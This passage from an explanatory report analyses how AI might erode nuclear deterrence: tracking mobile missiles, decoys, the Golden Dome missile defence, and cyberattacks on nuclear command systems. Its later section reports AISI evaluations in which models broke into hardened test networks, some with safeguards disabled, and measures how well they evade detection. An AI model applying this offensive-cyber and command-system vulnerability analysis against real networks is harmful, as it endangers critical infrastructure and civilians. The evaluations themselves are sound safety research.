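Lalwani, citing MacDonald's work, mentions other ways to protect the missiles, including netting over roads, decoys and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Metal mesh with holes smaller than the radar's wavelength reflects the beam almost as well as a solid sheet, so it hides whatever is under it. The Stanton proposal adds jammers. Only radar can watch large areas at night and through cloud, so blocking it reopens the gaps in coverage, whatever other satellites the attacker has. Nets and jammers are also quick to deploy, unlike the quieter submarines that the Soviet Union needed in the Cold War.

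An attacker could avoid the gaps by placing sensors near the launchers. A device hidden outside a garrison could report every truck that left, in any weather, and a swarm of such devices could follow the trucks. Israel's smuggled drones show that a well-prepared state can get equipment into an enemy's country. The tiny drones Aschenbrenner describes would do this on a vast scale. MacDonald's findings about satellites have little bearing on such a system, although its operators would have to hide it and get its signals out.

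### What a delay costs the attacker

If a satellite detects a launcher driving at 40 km an hour, five minutes later the launcher may be anywhere within about 3.3 km, an area of 35 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the radius is 20 km and the area is 1,257 square kilometres. Because area grows with the square of distance, cutting the delay from 30 minutes to five shrinks the search area 36-fold.

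Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified modelling, the attacker then bombards the area with nuclear warheads. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3.3 km, the attacker needs one warhead when the launcher has had five minutes to move and at least 36 when it has had 30. For 100 launchers, the total rises from 100 warheads to at least 3,600, about twice as many as the United States has deployed. Software that could read an image in seconds might therefore seem to make an impossible attack feasible.

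But the delay also includes the weapon's flight time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. If that is added to the processing time, the total delay falls only from 60 minutes to 35. The distance the launcher could have moved falls from 40 km to 23 km, and the area it could be in shrinks about threefold. With a missile fired from a submarine ten minutes away, the area shrinks about sevenfold. The attacker gets the full 36-fold reduction only if its weapon is already close by or can change its aim on the way.

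Roads help the attacker by limiting where a launcher can go. If a launcher can't leave a single road, the attacker has to cover 40 km of it after 30 minutes and 6.7 km after five. The shorter delay reduces the task sixfold, compared with 36-fold when the launcher can move in any direction, but the task is far smaller at either delay. A network with many junctions falls in between. The defender can respond by building faster launchers, which Winter-Levy mentions as a low-tech remedy. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover, as does doubling the attacker's delay.

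China's launchers may be in danger even if nobody can track them. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that the radar satellites the United States was then proposing could follow China's DF-31 missiles persistently if China took simple countermeasures. But he thought the missiles still might not survive, because the United States had so many warheads. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor information by hitting more places.

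### What decoys do

Decoys are vehicles built to look and behave like launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software identifies 95% of the launchers but also flags 5% of the decoys as launchers. The software reports 140 targets, of which 95 are launchers and 45 are decoys, and misses five launchers. The attacker would waste weapons on the 45 decoys, but the reason not to attack is that the five missed launchers could still be used to retaliate.

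Attackers can look at a vehicle more than once. Suppose they treat it as a target if the software flags it on any of several looks, and the software's errors on each look are independent.

| Looks at each vehicle | Launchers missed, on average | Decoys flagged | Total targets | Chance of missing no launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 140 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 88 | 188 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 128 | 228 | 99% |

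After three looks, the attacker has 228 targets and has almost certainly found every launcher, despite the 900 decoys. Decoys that fool the software only by chance are nearly useless against an attacker who looks repeatedly.

Good decoys are mistaken for launchers because they look like them, so they will be mistaken again on the satellite's next pass. A launcher under a net will also stay hidden however many times the satellite returns. If decoys and launchers look identical to every sensor the attacker has, each vehicle is still only 10% likely to be real after repeated looks, and the attacker has to hit all 1,000. With a 30-minute delay and 36 warheads for each vehicle, it would need 36,000 warheads, almost ten times the whole American stockpile.

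A country can also disguise its launchers as something common. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary articulated lorries were on Soviet roads. If there were 300,000, software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 300 false targets. According to Fetter and Sankaran, even the sharpest satellite images could not have shown which lorries carried missiles. Guards, radio traffic or an informer might still have revealed them.

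Radio signals are easy to fake too. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce decoy transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones, and that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one. They add that a country may hold back some of its tricks during peacetime exercises, so the attacker's software would have no chance to learn them.

### Whether the search is too hard to compute

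Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, has warned that sensors everywhere, combined with big-data analysis, could let an adversary reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. The strategist Paul Bracken has suggested that AI will combine data from many kinds of sensors, making it more useful than the same data taken separately. According to the Arms Control Association's review, Edward Geist examines both claims in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He makes two arguments against them.

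His first argument is that combining sensor data may be computationally intractable when the opponent is trying to deceive. Suppose a satellite photographs ten similar trucks and photographs them again half an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the two pictures, but standard methods can find the best match without checking them all. With five pictures there are about 1.7 × 10²⁶ combinations. The general problem is NP-hard once there are three or more pictures. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most specialists think none exists. False detections, missed detections and decoys add still more combinations.

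However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. One is assigning interceptors to stop as many incoming warheads as possible. The blog extrasmall0 reports that Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved examples with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets in under seven minutes on a laptop, and proved that the answers were the best possible. Engineers who track aircraft and ships routinely use approximate methods that discard unlikely combinations early and usually give good results.

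The hider can also face hard computations. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies how to mislead a robot towards a false goal by altering some of its sensors on a limited budget. The paper proves that finding the best set of alterations is NP-hard, but also gives a method for finding it that works at larger scales. So a proof of hardness doesn't show that either side will fail.

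Geist's argument still has some force, because a country hiding its launchers can deliberately make them harder to track. It can send similar trucks through the same tunnel at the same time so that their tracks cross, whereas nobody arranges the positions of incoming warheads to make the assignment slow to compute. An approximate answer also may not be good enough, since matching 99 tracks out of 100 correctly could still leave one missile free to fire. Worst-case intractability is therefore a reason to doubt that a map of the launchers would ever be complete, though it does not rule out a very good map of where they probably are.

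Geist's other argument, that AI also improves deception, doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns missing information, which extra computing power can't supply. According to a description of his book on the bookseller's site krainaksiazek.pl, Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that spread so much easily made fakery that they help whoever wants to confuse others.

A much more advanced AI could respond to decoys by designing new sensors. A decoy that matches a launcher in photographs and on radar may still weigh less, leave shallower tracks or travel with fewer guards. A country hiding its missiles has to fool every sensor the attacker has, including ones it doesn't know about, which is harder if its technology is far behind. But a tunnel still hides a launcher from any sensor that can't see through rock.

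### Launchers still in their garrisons

All of these methods protect launchers that have left their bases. In peacetime many remain in their garrisons, which satellites can see. CSIS applied Wu Riqiang's 2020 model to an American attack on China's mobile intercontinental missiles. The model assumes that launchers would move in a crisis to underground sites away from their garrisons, which would give the United States several chances to spot them. The results suggest that very few would survive a surprise attack in peacetime unless China changed how it disperses them.

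More launchers would survive on high alert, but an American attack in the 2030s could still leave at most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads, out of a force considerably larger than today's. The result depends on assumed chances of detection, and MacDonald's work suggests crews could reduce those chances by operating more carefully. If the United States held back half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, the attack would also use up too many of the rest.

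China could send more launchers out earlier, but Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker able to see preparations for dispersal might feel pressure to strike before the launchers left. AI that monitored garrisons continuously would detect those preparations sooner, so it could make a crisis more dangerous even if it never found a dispersed launcher.

Thirty warheads of the size China uses would devastate American cities. They are also few enough that supporters of a stronger American missile defence hope it could intercept them.

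## Missile defence and the Golden Dome plan

Missile defence could end mutual assured destruction by intercepting missiles after launch, without anyone having to find the submarines or trucks that fire them. The difficulty would depend on whether a first strike had already destroyed much of the arsenal. Russia could launch more than a thousand warheads in an all-out attack, while China might have fewer than thirty left on its mobile missiles after an American first strike.

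### From launch to interception

According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, a modern solid-fuel missile burns for less than three minutes in its boost phase. Its warheads then coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes in the midcourse phase. In the terminal phase they fall through the atmosphere for about 30 seconds, so a defence that intercepts them only then can protect just a small area.

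Satellites detect a missile launch from the heat of the exhaust, but clouds can hide the exhaust until the missile is about 7 km up. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) cites a 2003 American Physical Society study that allowed 30 seconds for a solid-fuel missile to climb that high and another 15 for the defender to work out where it was going. AI might shorten the 15 seconds of tracking, but the 30 seconds before detection depend on the sensors.

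Radars and satellites then track the missile and its warheads while software predicts their paths. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could improve the predictions and speed up decisions. The predictions would improve only a little for a warhead coasting through space, because physicists can already calculate its path, and more for a weapon that manoeuvres.

AI could help most in telling warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon decoy, so it keeps pace with a heavy warhead, and a good decoy also imitates the warhead's heat and radar echo. Machine learning could combine readings from many sensors to find small differences between the two. But the software would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have every reason to hide that data. They could also corrupt it by flying misleading decoys in tests they expect the United States to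 watch.

Ordinary software already assigns interceptors to targets well, as the 10,000-weapon example solved on a laptop suggests. Speed could still save interceptors. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, a defender who can see the result of one shot before firing another uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per target instead of two, and stops just as many targets. Whether there is time for a second shot depends on how fast the interceptors fly and where they are based.

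In the last step, the interceptor has to collide with its target. The physicist David Wright says in Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* that this now works a fairly high percentage of the time "under good circumstances". AI would help here indirectly, through better materials, lighter designs and cheaper production.

### Decoys and the number of interceptors

Suppose a rival fires 300 warheads and the defender sends two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of hitting, independently of the other, both miss 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The defender uses 600 interceptors, and 12 warheads get through on average. A 90% chance of stopping all 300 would take five interceptors per warhead, or 1,500 in total.

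Decoys raise the number of interceptors needed much faster. The table is still based on two interceptors per object, and on the assumption that the defender has to shoot at everything that could be a warhead.

| Attack with 300 warheads | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 300 | 600 |
| 10 decoys per warhead, none ruled out | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 10 decoys per warhead, AI rules out 90% | 600 | 1,200 |
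| 100 decoys per warhead, AI rules out 90% | 3,300 | 6,600 |

AI that ruled out 90% of the decoys would save 5,400 interceptors, but the rival could cancel the saving by deploying ten times as many decoys. Space and weight limits on each missile restrict how many it can carry, though balloon decoys weigh little.

The software would also mistake some warheads for decoys. If it did this with 2% of them, six warheads would arrive without anyone firing at them, and the average number getting through would rise from 12 to about 18. Two interceptors that rely on the same faulty radar track will probably both miss.

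### Interceptors in orbit

A defender can avoid most of the decoy problem by hitting the missile while its rocket is still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the interceptor has to be close by, and for launches from deep inside Russia or China it would have to be in orbit. Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth, so most are out of range of any particular launch.

Stein and his co-authors estimate how many orbiting interceptors are needed by dividing the area the satellites patrol by the area one interceptor can reach. If a missile burns for 100 seconds, the defender takes 30 seconds to respond, and the interceptor flies at 4 km a second, it can travel 280 km in the remaining 70 seconds and so covers about 246,000 square kilometres. Satellites that pass as far north as North Korea patrol about 347 million square kilometres. The defender therefore needs about 1,400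 interceptors in orbit to have one in range, or 5,600 for four missiles launched together.

The same method gives these totals for four missiles with other response and burn times:

| Time to respond | Missile burns for 100 seconds | Missile burns for 190 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 9,100 | 1,300 |
| 30 seconds | 5,600 | 1,100 |
| 15 seconds | 3,800 | 900 |

Cutting the response time from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the number of interceptors needed by more than half against the faster-burning missile and by about a third against the slower one, whose burn time is a rough guess for China's DF-31. But a rival that switched from the slower missile to the faster one would force the defender to buy at least four times as many interceptors, even if AI kept the response time at 15 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn time would be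 only 5% heavier. A 15-second response also leaves no time for a person to decide, so Stein and colleagues warn that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

These totals understate what the defender would need, because they assume one shot per missile and an interceptor that reaches full speed instantly. According to *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026), the American Physical Society's 2025 study found that stopping one solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors.

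### What the United States is planning

On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered a national missile defence that would include interceptors in space. His administration soon renamed it Golden Dome. Trump said its success rate would be "very close to 100 percent", as quoted in 404 Media's *Scientists Explain Why Trump's $175 Billion Golden Dome Is a Fantasy*.

General Michael Guetlein, the programme's head, said in September 2026 that its first stage would mostly connect and deploy systems the Pentagon already owns, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. This stage would aim to deter a limited attack by a rogue state, or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on a country's leaders). A second stage, due in 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors. The programme's official purpose remains broader than the first stage's aim. Assistant Secretary Berkowitz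 told Congress in his written statement that Golden Dome would defend the country against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries".

Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimated about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that met Trump's order. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different systems, because the Pentagon had not said what it would deploy. Guetlein complained that CBO had not consulted his office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*.

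To estimate the cost, CBO had to design its own system, with 7,800 interceptors in orbit, 180 large interceptors at three ground sites, 192 smaller ones at four other sites, and regional defences. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's finding that the orbital layer could engage only ten missiles at once. Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

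The orbital layer accounts for about 60% of CBO's total. Each satellite would cost an average of $22 million and last five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years, at a cost of about $660 billion. Launches make up less than 5% of the layer's cost, so AI could save the most in manufacturing and development. At $1.3 million each, which Stein's team uses as an unlikely best case, 30,000 interceptors would cost $39 billion before launch. Cheaper production could therefore remove the cost objection, even if AI-driven growth did not make the full price affordable.

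The programme is at the prototype stage. The Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion, with flight demonstrations due in 2027. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and several other firms from parts of the competition after early tests. According to The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*, Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon will drop the orbital boost-phase layer if it is too expensive or too hard to scale up.

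The programme may also run short of money. Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. Democrats, many of whom oppose the programme, take control of Congress in January.

### The test record

The United States has spent almost $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over 70 years. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, conclude that the country has yet to show that any of its systems can intercept even one warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. Some tests have succeeded, but under much easier conditions. Lamb and Grego consider a comprehensive shield almost certainly infeasible.

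The main homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, fires interceptors at warheads in space. War on the Rocks describes its tests as few, scripted and "designed for success". None included a realistic attack with several warheads, sophisticated decoys or strikes on the system's own sensors. In 2020 the smaller SM-3 Block IIA interceptor hit a target resembling an intercontinental missile, but the target was simple and the conditions favourable. Guetlein has said that Patriot and THAAD, which the US Army uses against shorter-range missiles, currently protect no American cities.

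Israel's defences have done well in war, intercepting a reported total of about 85% of Iran's ballistic missiles and drones in June 2025, according to Scientific American. At the same rate, four or five out of 30 nuclear warheads would get through. Israel is also much smaller than the United States, and many of the weapons fired at it are slower and simpler than intercontinental missiles.

The physicists' reviews overlap because Frederick Lamb worked on both the American Physical Society's 2025 study and a paper with Laura Grego. The reviews are persuasive about existing systems but less so about systems that AI might design in future. Engineers would still have to test those systems against decoys that a rival had never revealed. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon cites the impossibility of realistic testing as one reason human-level AI would not produce a perfect defence.

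### How a rival could respond

A rival's easiest response is to launch more missiles at once. If a constellation of orbital interceptors can engage ten missiles, it can't engage an eleventh. The rival could also fire cheap unarmed rockets to use up interceptors before the real attack.

Countries can also make their missiles harder to intercept. Most missiles that carry several warheads release them one at a time from a single vehicle, called a bus, so an interceptor that hits the bus before it releases any destroys them all. In 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small bus. Once these small buses separate, an interceptor can destroy only one warhead.

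The interceptors are vulnerable to attack. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed. But a rival would only have to destroy enough satellites to open a gap over its missile fields.

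Hypersonic glide vehicles leave the usual ballistic path and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. AI could help predict their movements, but an interceptor still needs the fuel and agility to follow them.

Orbital weapons avoid defences by approaching from an unexpected direction. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. Putin has suggested that Russia's Sarmat missile could reach the United States over the South Pole, which would bypass much of the American warning and defence network. Space-based defence has an advantage here because interceptors above the launch site, if they survive, could attack a Sarmat as it took off, whatever its direction.

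Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered drone earlier known as Status-6, travels underwater rather than through space. At 100 km an hour, it would take just over two days to cross 5,000 km of ocean. That would be too slow for a surprise attack, but the threat of delayed retaliation can still deter. To stop Poseidon, the United States would need undersea sensors and weapons near its coasts, which Golden Dome would not supply.

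Winter-Levy suggests that a state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory beforehand, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop such devices. But relying on them would be dangerous, because the enemy might find them in peacetime and the government that planted them would have trouble controlling them from far away. They would deter the enemy only if it knew or suspected they were there, in which case it would search for them.

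### A small defence after a first strike

CBO's 180 large ground-based interceptors would do little against an all-out attack. If a rival fired 300 warheads without decoys, and each interceptor again had a 0.8 chance of hitting, the defence would stop 144 and let 156 through.

If a first strike had left the rival with only 30 warheads, the defender could fire six interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop them all. If each warhead were accompanied by ten indistinguishable decoys, the defender would have 180 interceptors for 330 objects, and about 17 warheads would get through. But if AI ruled out 90% of those decoys, 60 objects would remain, and the defender could fire three interceptors at each. It would then have about a 79% chance of stopping every warhead.

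A 21% chance of losing at least one city would still deter most governments, and the real chance would be higher if the interceptors shared a flaw. But the rival can't be sure that this risk would deter a government that thought war was coming anyway and hoped to limit the damage. The rival also can't observe how well American software recognises decoys. It therefore has reason to plan for a better defence than the United States may have.

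Russia and China made this objection in a May 2025 joint statement that accused the United States of using Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*. Berkowitz rejects the argument, saying that stability can't depend on leaving American society vulnerable and that Moscow and Beijing really want to keep their ability to coerce or attack the United States (The Washington Times, 2026).

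Some of the plan's aims are hard to object to. Protecting American leaders from a decapitation strike makes American retaliation more certain without weakening any other country's ability to retaliate. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) also defends Golden Dome as a way to counter limited nuclear attacks meant to coerce. Even a modest defence could force an enemy to fire many missiles instead of one or two, which is a much harder decision. But the same interceptors could be used to stop retaliation after an American first strike, and Russia and China can't verify American intentions.

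Russia began responding to American missile defences well before Golden Dome. In 2018 Putin presented Poseidon and other new weapons as an answer to those defences, although they could have stopped only a very small attack. Russia was apparently preparing for what the defences might become, which suggests that a rival would start responding to an AI-designed shield years before it worked.

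## Attacks on nuclear command and communications

A missile that survives a first strike and could get past any defence still cannot be used to retaliate unless its crew receives an order to fire. An attacker could therefore try to cut crews off from their leaders, or keep those leaders from learning that an attack has begun. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could most plausibly do this through cyberattacks, which are also the hardest part of the problem to assess.

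### What the system consists of

Staff of the American nuclear command system watch for attacks, draw up war plans, connect the president with advisers, send orders and keep the forces ready (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the network is made up of 250 separate systems, while Lalwani puts the number at more than 150.

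Warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a launch within minutes. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. Officers look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, before they tell the president that an attack is under way. An attacker would have to blind both the satellites and the radars to hide a launch.

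The main command posts are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska. If an attack destroyed them, the president could give orders from the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747. Another aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can launch the land-based missiles itself. Orders travel by telephone line, undersea cable, radio and satellite, partly over commercial networks.

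Cortino and Murphy describe nuclear command and communications as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. One piece, from 1961, was a missile that would have broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. A patchwork is expensive to maintain, but it also makes a single failure unlikely to cut off all communications.

AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts, target command aircraft or disable warning satellites. It would help less against the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground. Their locations may be known, but they would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The links between command posts and forces look more vulnerable. Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether some of these links would survive a war.

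### What a delay is worth

After a cyberattack, operators can restart computers, switch to another radio or send the order by aircraft, so the attack usually causes a delay. Winter-Levy suggests that the attacker could use the delay to find submarines and mobile launchers, though how much it would help depends on the weapons.

Disrupting command and communications helps an attacker most against missiles in silos. Suppose that satellites need two minutes to detect an attack, officers take eight to assess it and reach the president, the president takes six to decide, and the crews take five to launch. Retaliation would begin after 21 minutes, nine minutes before missiles with a 30-minute flight time arrived. A ten-minute disruption would leave the silo missiles on the ground when the warheads hit. Such a disruption would deprive China of the main benefit of its new early-warning system, and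 its missiles would have to survive the strike.

A short delay matters less for mobile launchers, though several hours would give the attacker time to look again for those it had missed. Against submarines, a delay of hours or days achieves almost nothing. In Stefanick's example of ten American submarines searching five bastions, one extra day gives a 1.6% chance of finding each boat. A thorough search would take months, and an attacker would struggle to keep every communication channel blocked for that long.

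A cyberattack that delayed a rival's retaliation without preventing it might still make it much weaker, because missile defences could engage more missiles if the launches were spread out. The Congressional Budget Office's orbital layer could engage at most ten missiles at once, so if a rival launched 30 surviving missiles together, at least 20 would get past it. If disrupted communications spread the same launches over an hour, in groups of ten, fresh interceptors could move into range between groups and engage all 30.

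### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. In May a newer version finished it in six of ten. That version also completed a range focused on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

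Those networks were small and undefended, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

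OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI's later success against a "hardened" network doesn't necessarily contradict this, because AISI had switched off some of Windows' strongest protections for technical reasons.

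### From test networks to military ones

AISI's test made the attack easier in other ways too. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no human or AI defenders responded to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. That mistake matters for any comparison with NC3, because getting in from outside is likely to be the hardest part of attacking an isolated military network.

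Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling"; more computing power or a human partner might have improved them.

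None of these tests involved a classified or partly analogue network. A model can learn a lot about Windows from public documents, but very little about a military system few people have seen. It also can't exploit software flaws in equipment that has no software. Real AI-assisted attacks have so far mostly gone after easier targets. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen since September used known weaknesses in internet-connected systems.

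However, the United States plans to replace its 1980s NC3 technology with digital systems, as The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* describes. It expects to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034. Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks that may not have been tested under all wartime conditions. The American system could become more vulnerable to cyberattacks while AI is getting better at carrying them out.

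### How defenders can respond

In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon lists air-gapping among a defender's options, along with decoys and randomisation. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so an attacker can't repeatedly try to break in from a distance. But an attacker could still get in through the updates and replacement parts that engineers have to bring in, or through the data that a warning system has to receive from satellites and radars.

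Redundancy works best when the backup systems don't share software. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one program. The attacker then has a 30% chance of disabling all three communication links if they run the same program, but a 2.7% chance if they run three unrelated programs. Better AI would reduce this advantage. If it raised the attacker's chance against each program to 80%, the chance of disabling three links running unrelated programs would be 51%. The advantage is also smaller in practice because different programs often share components.

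Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and they have an advantage over outsiders because they have the source code and can work on the real system. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. NC3 operators may not be able to act that quickly, because their systems have to work at all times and a bad repair could cause the failure an attacker wanted.

The defender's AI also has to be good enough to find the flaws that an attacker's AI could find. OpenAI is limiting access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions, initially to a small group of testers. The strongest argument for the cyber route is that a government with much better AI than its rival might find flaws that the rival's own models had missed. Unlike an ocean-wide sensor network or thousands of interceptors, a cyberattack needs no new factories, so a sudden lead in AI could give a government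 a usable weapon much sooner and with less warning.

### Staying hidden and testing the attack

An attacker can't assume that access gained today will still work on the day of a war. Suppose the defender has a 2% chance each week of closing a route in, perhaps by accident while replacing a computer. After a year, the attacker has a 35% chance of still having it. If the plan depends on three such routes, each with the same independent risk, the chance of still having all three is about 4%. An attacker can break in again, and AI could make that easier, but every new attempt gives the defender another chance to notice.

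Models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it beat Sol by a wide margin on most of the other tests. A criminal who is detected half the time can move on to another victim, but a government detected inside a rival's NC3 may have exposed its whole plan and started a crisis.

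The attacker also has to know that the malware will work. Winter-Levy points out that testing it on the real network could look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker has to build a copy. The copy can only be as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about a secret system. In Zero Energy, the models learned by running experiments on the target itself. Against NC3, they would have to run most of their experiments on the copy, and any mistake in it might stay hidden until the attack.

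More intelligent models could design better experiments and infer some missing details. But an unknown backup radio could still carry the launch order, and the attacker might learn of it only when the missiles launched.

### Orders that outlive the leaders

Some states have arranged to retaliate even if an attack kills their leaders and destroys every link to their forces. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. Lalwani explains that a submarine's commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

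A cyberattack can't intercept an order that is already on board a submarine, and an attacker can't know what the letter says. Even if the attacker thinks there is only a 25% chance that the letter orders retaliation, destroying the British government carries that risk of a nuclear response from each commander who opens a letter and can carry it out.

The weak point in the procedure is the commander's decision that Britain no longer exists, because a cyberattack that silenced British transmitters would produce some of the same evidence as a nuclear attack. The procedure is therefore safer if the commander has to check several different signs and wait, and a submarine that nobody can find has time to do both.

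The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says its designers meant it to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the national leadership. Former Soviet officers have described a less automatic system, which leaders would activate in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a protected bunker could send the launch order by rocket. These accounts rely heavily on memory, so it remains uncertain how much the system could do without the crew.

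In either version, killing the leadership would not have been enough to prevent retaliation. But unlike a sealed letter, Perimeter had sensors that an attacker could try to hack. False sensor data might have stopped a justified launch or helped to cause a mistaken one.

### The price of this insurance

American NC3 has to meet an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order to launch, and must never launch by accident or without one. The two goals conflict. For example, pre-delegation (authorising commanders in advance to launch in certain circumstances) makes retaliation more certain after the president's death, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

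If pre-delegation created a one in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 5%. If it also removed a one in 10,000 annual chance of a disarming attack, and the two disasters were equally bad, it would add ten times as much risk as it removed.

Fear of AI could change that calculation. By the same reasoning, a government would find pre-delegation worthwhile if it believed its rival's AI had raised the annual chance of a disarming attack to one in 100. The added danger would be real even if that belief were wrong, as with the tracking systems that worried Geist and Lohn.

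Automatic launch has a similar drawback, because nobody can question a bad signal. The United States says it will keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment rules out pre-delegation, since a commander given launch authority in advance is still human.

Governments can reduce the danger by making their weapons harder to destroy. A country with submarines safely at sea can give a commander weeks to find out what has happened, while one that expects to lose its missiles within 30 minutes has much more reason to rely on automatic systems or authorise launches in advance.

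### When spying looks like an attack

States have good reasons to spy on each other's NC3. They want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch and how its leaders would give the order. But a spy who can read messages may also be able to block them, and a government that discovers an intruder often can't tell whether the intruder meant to read messages or block them.

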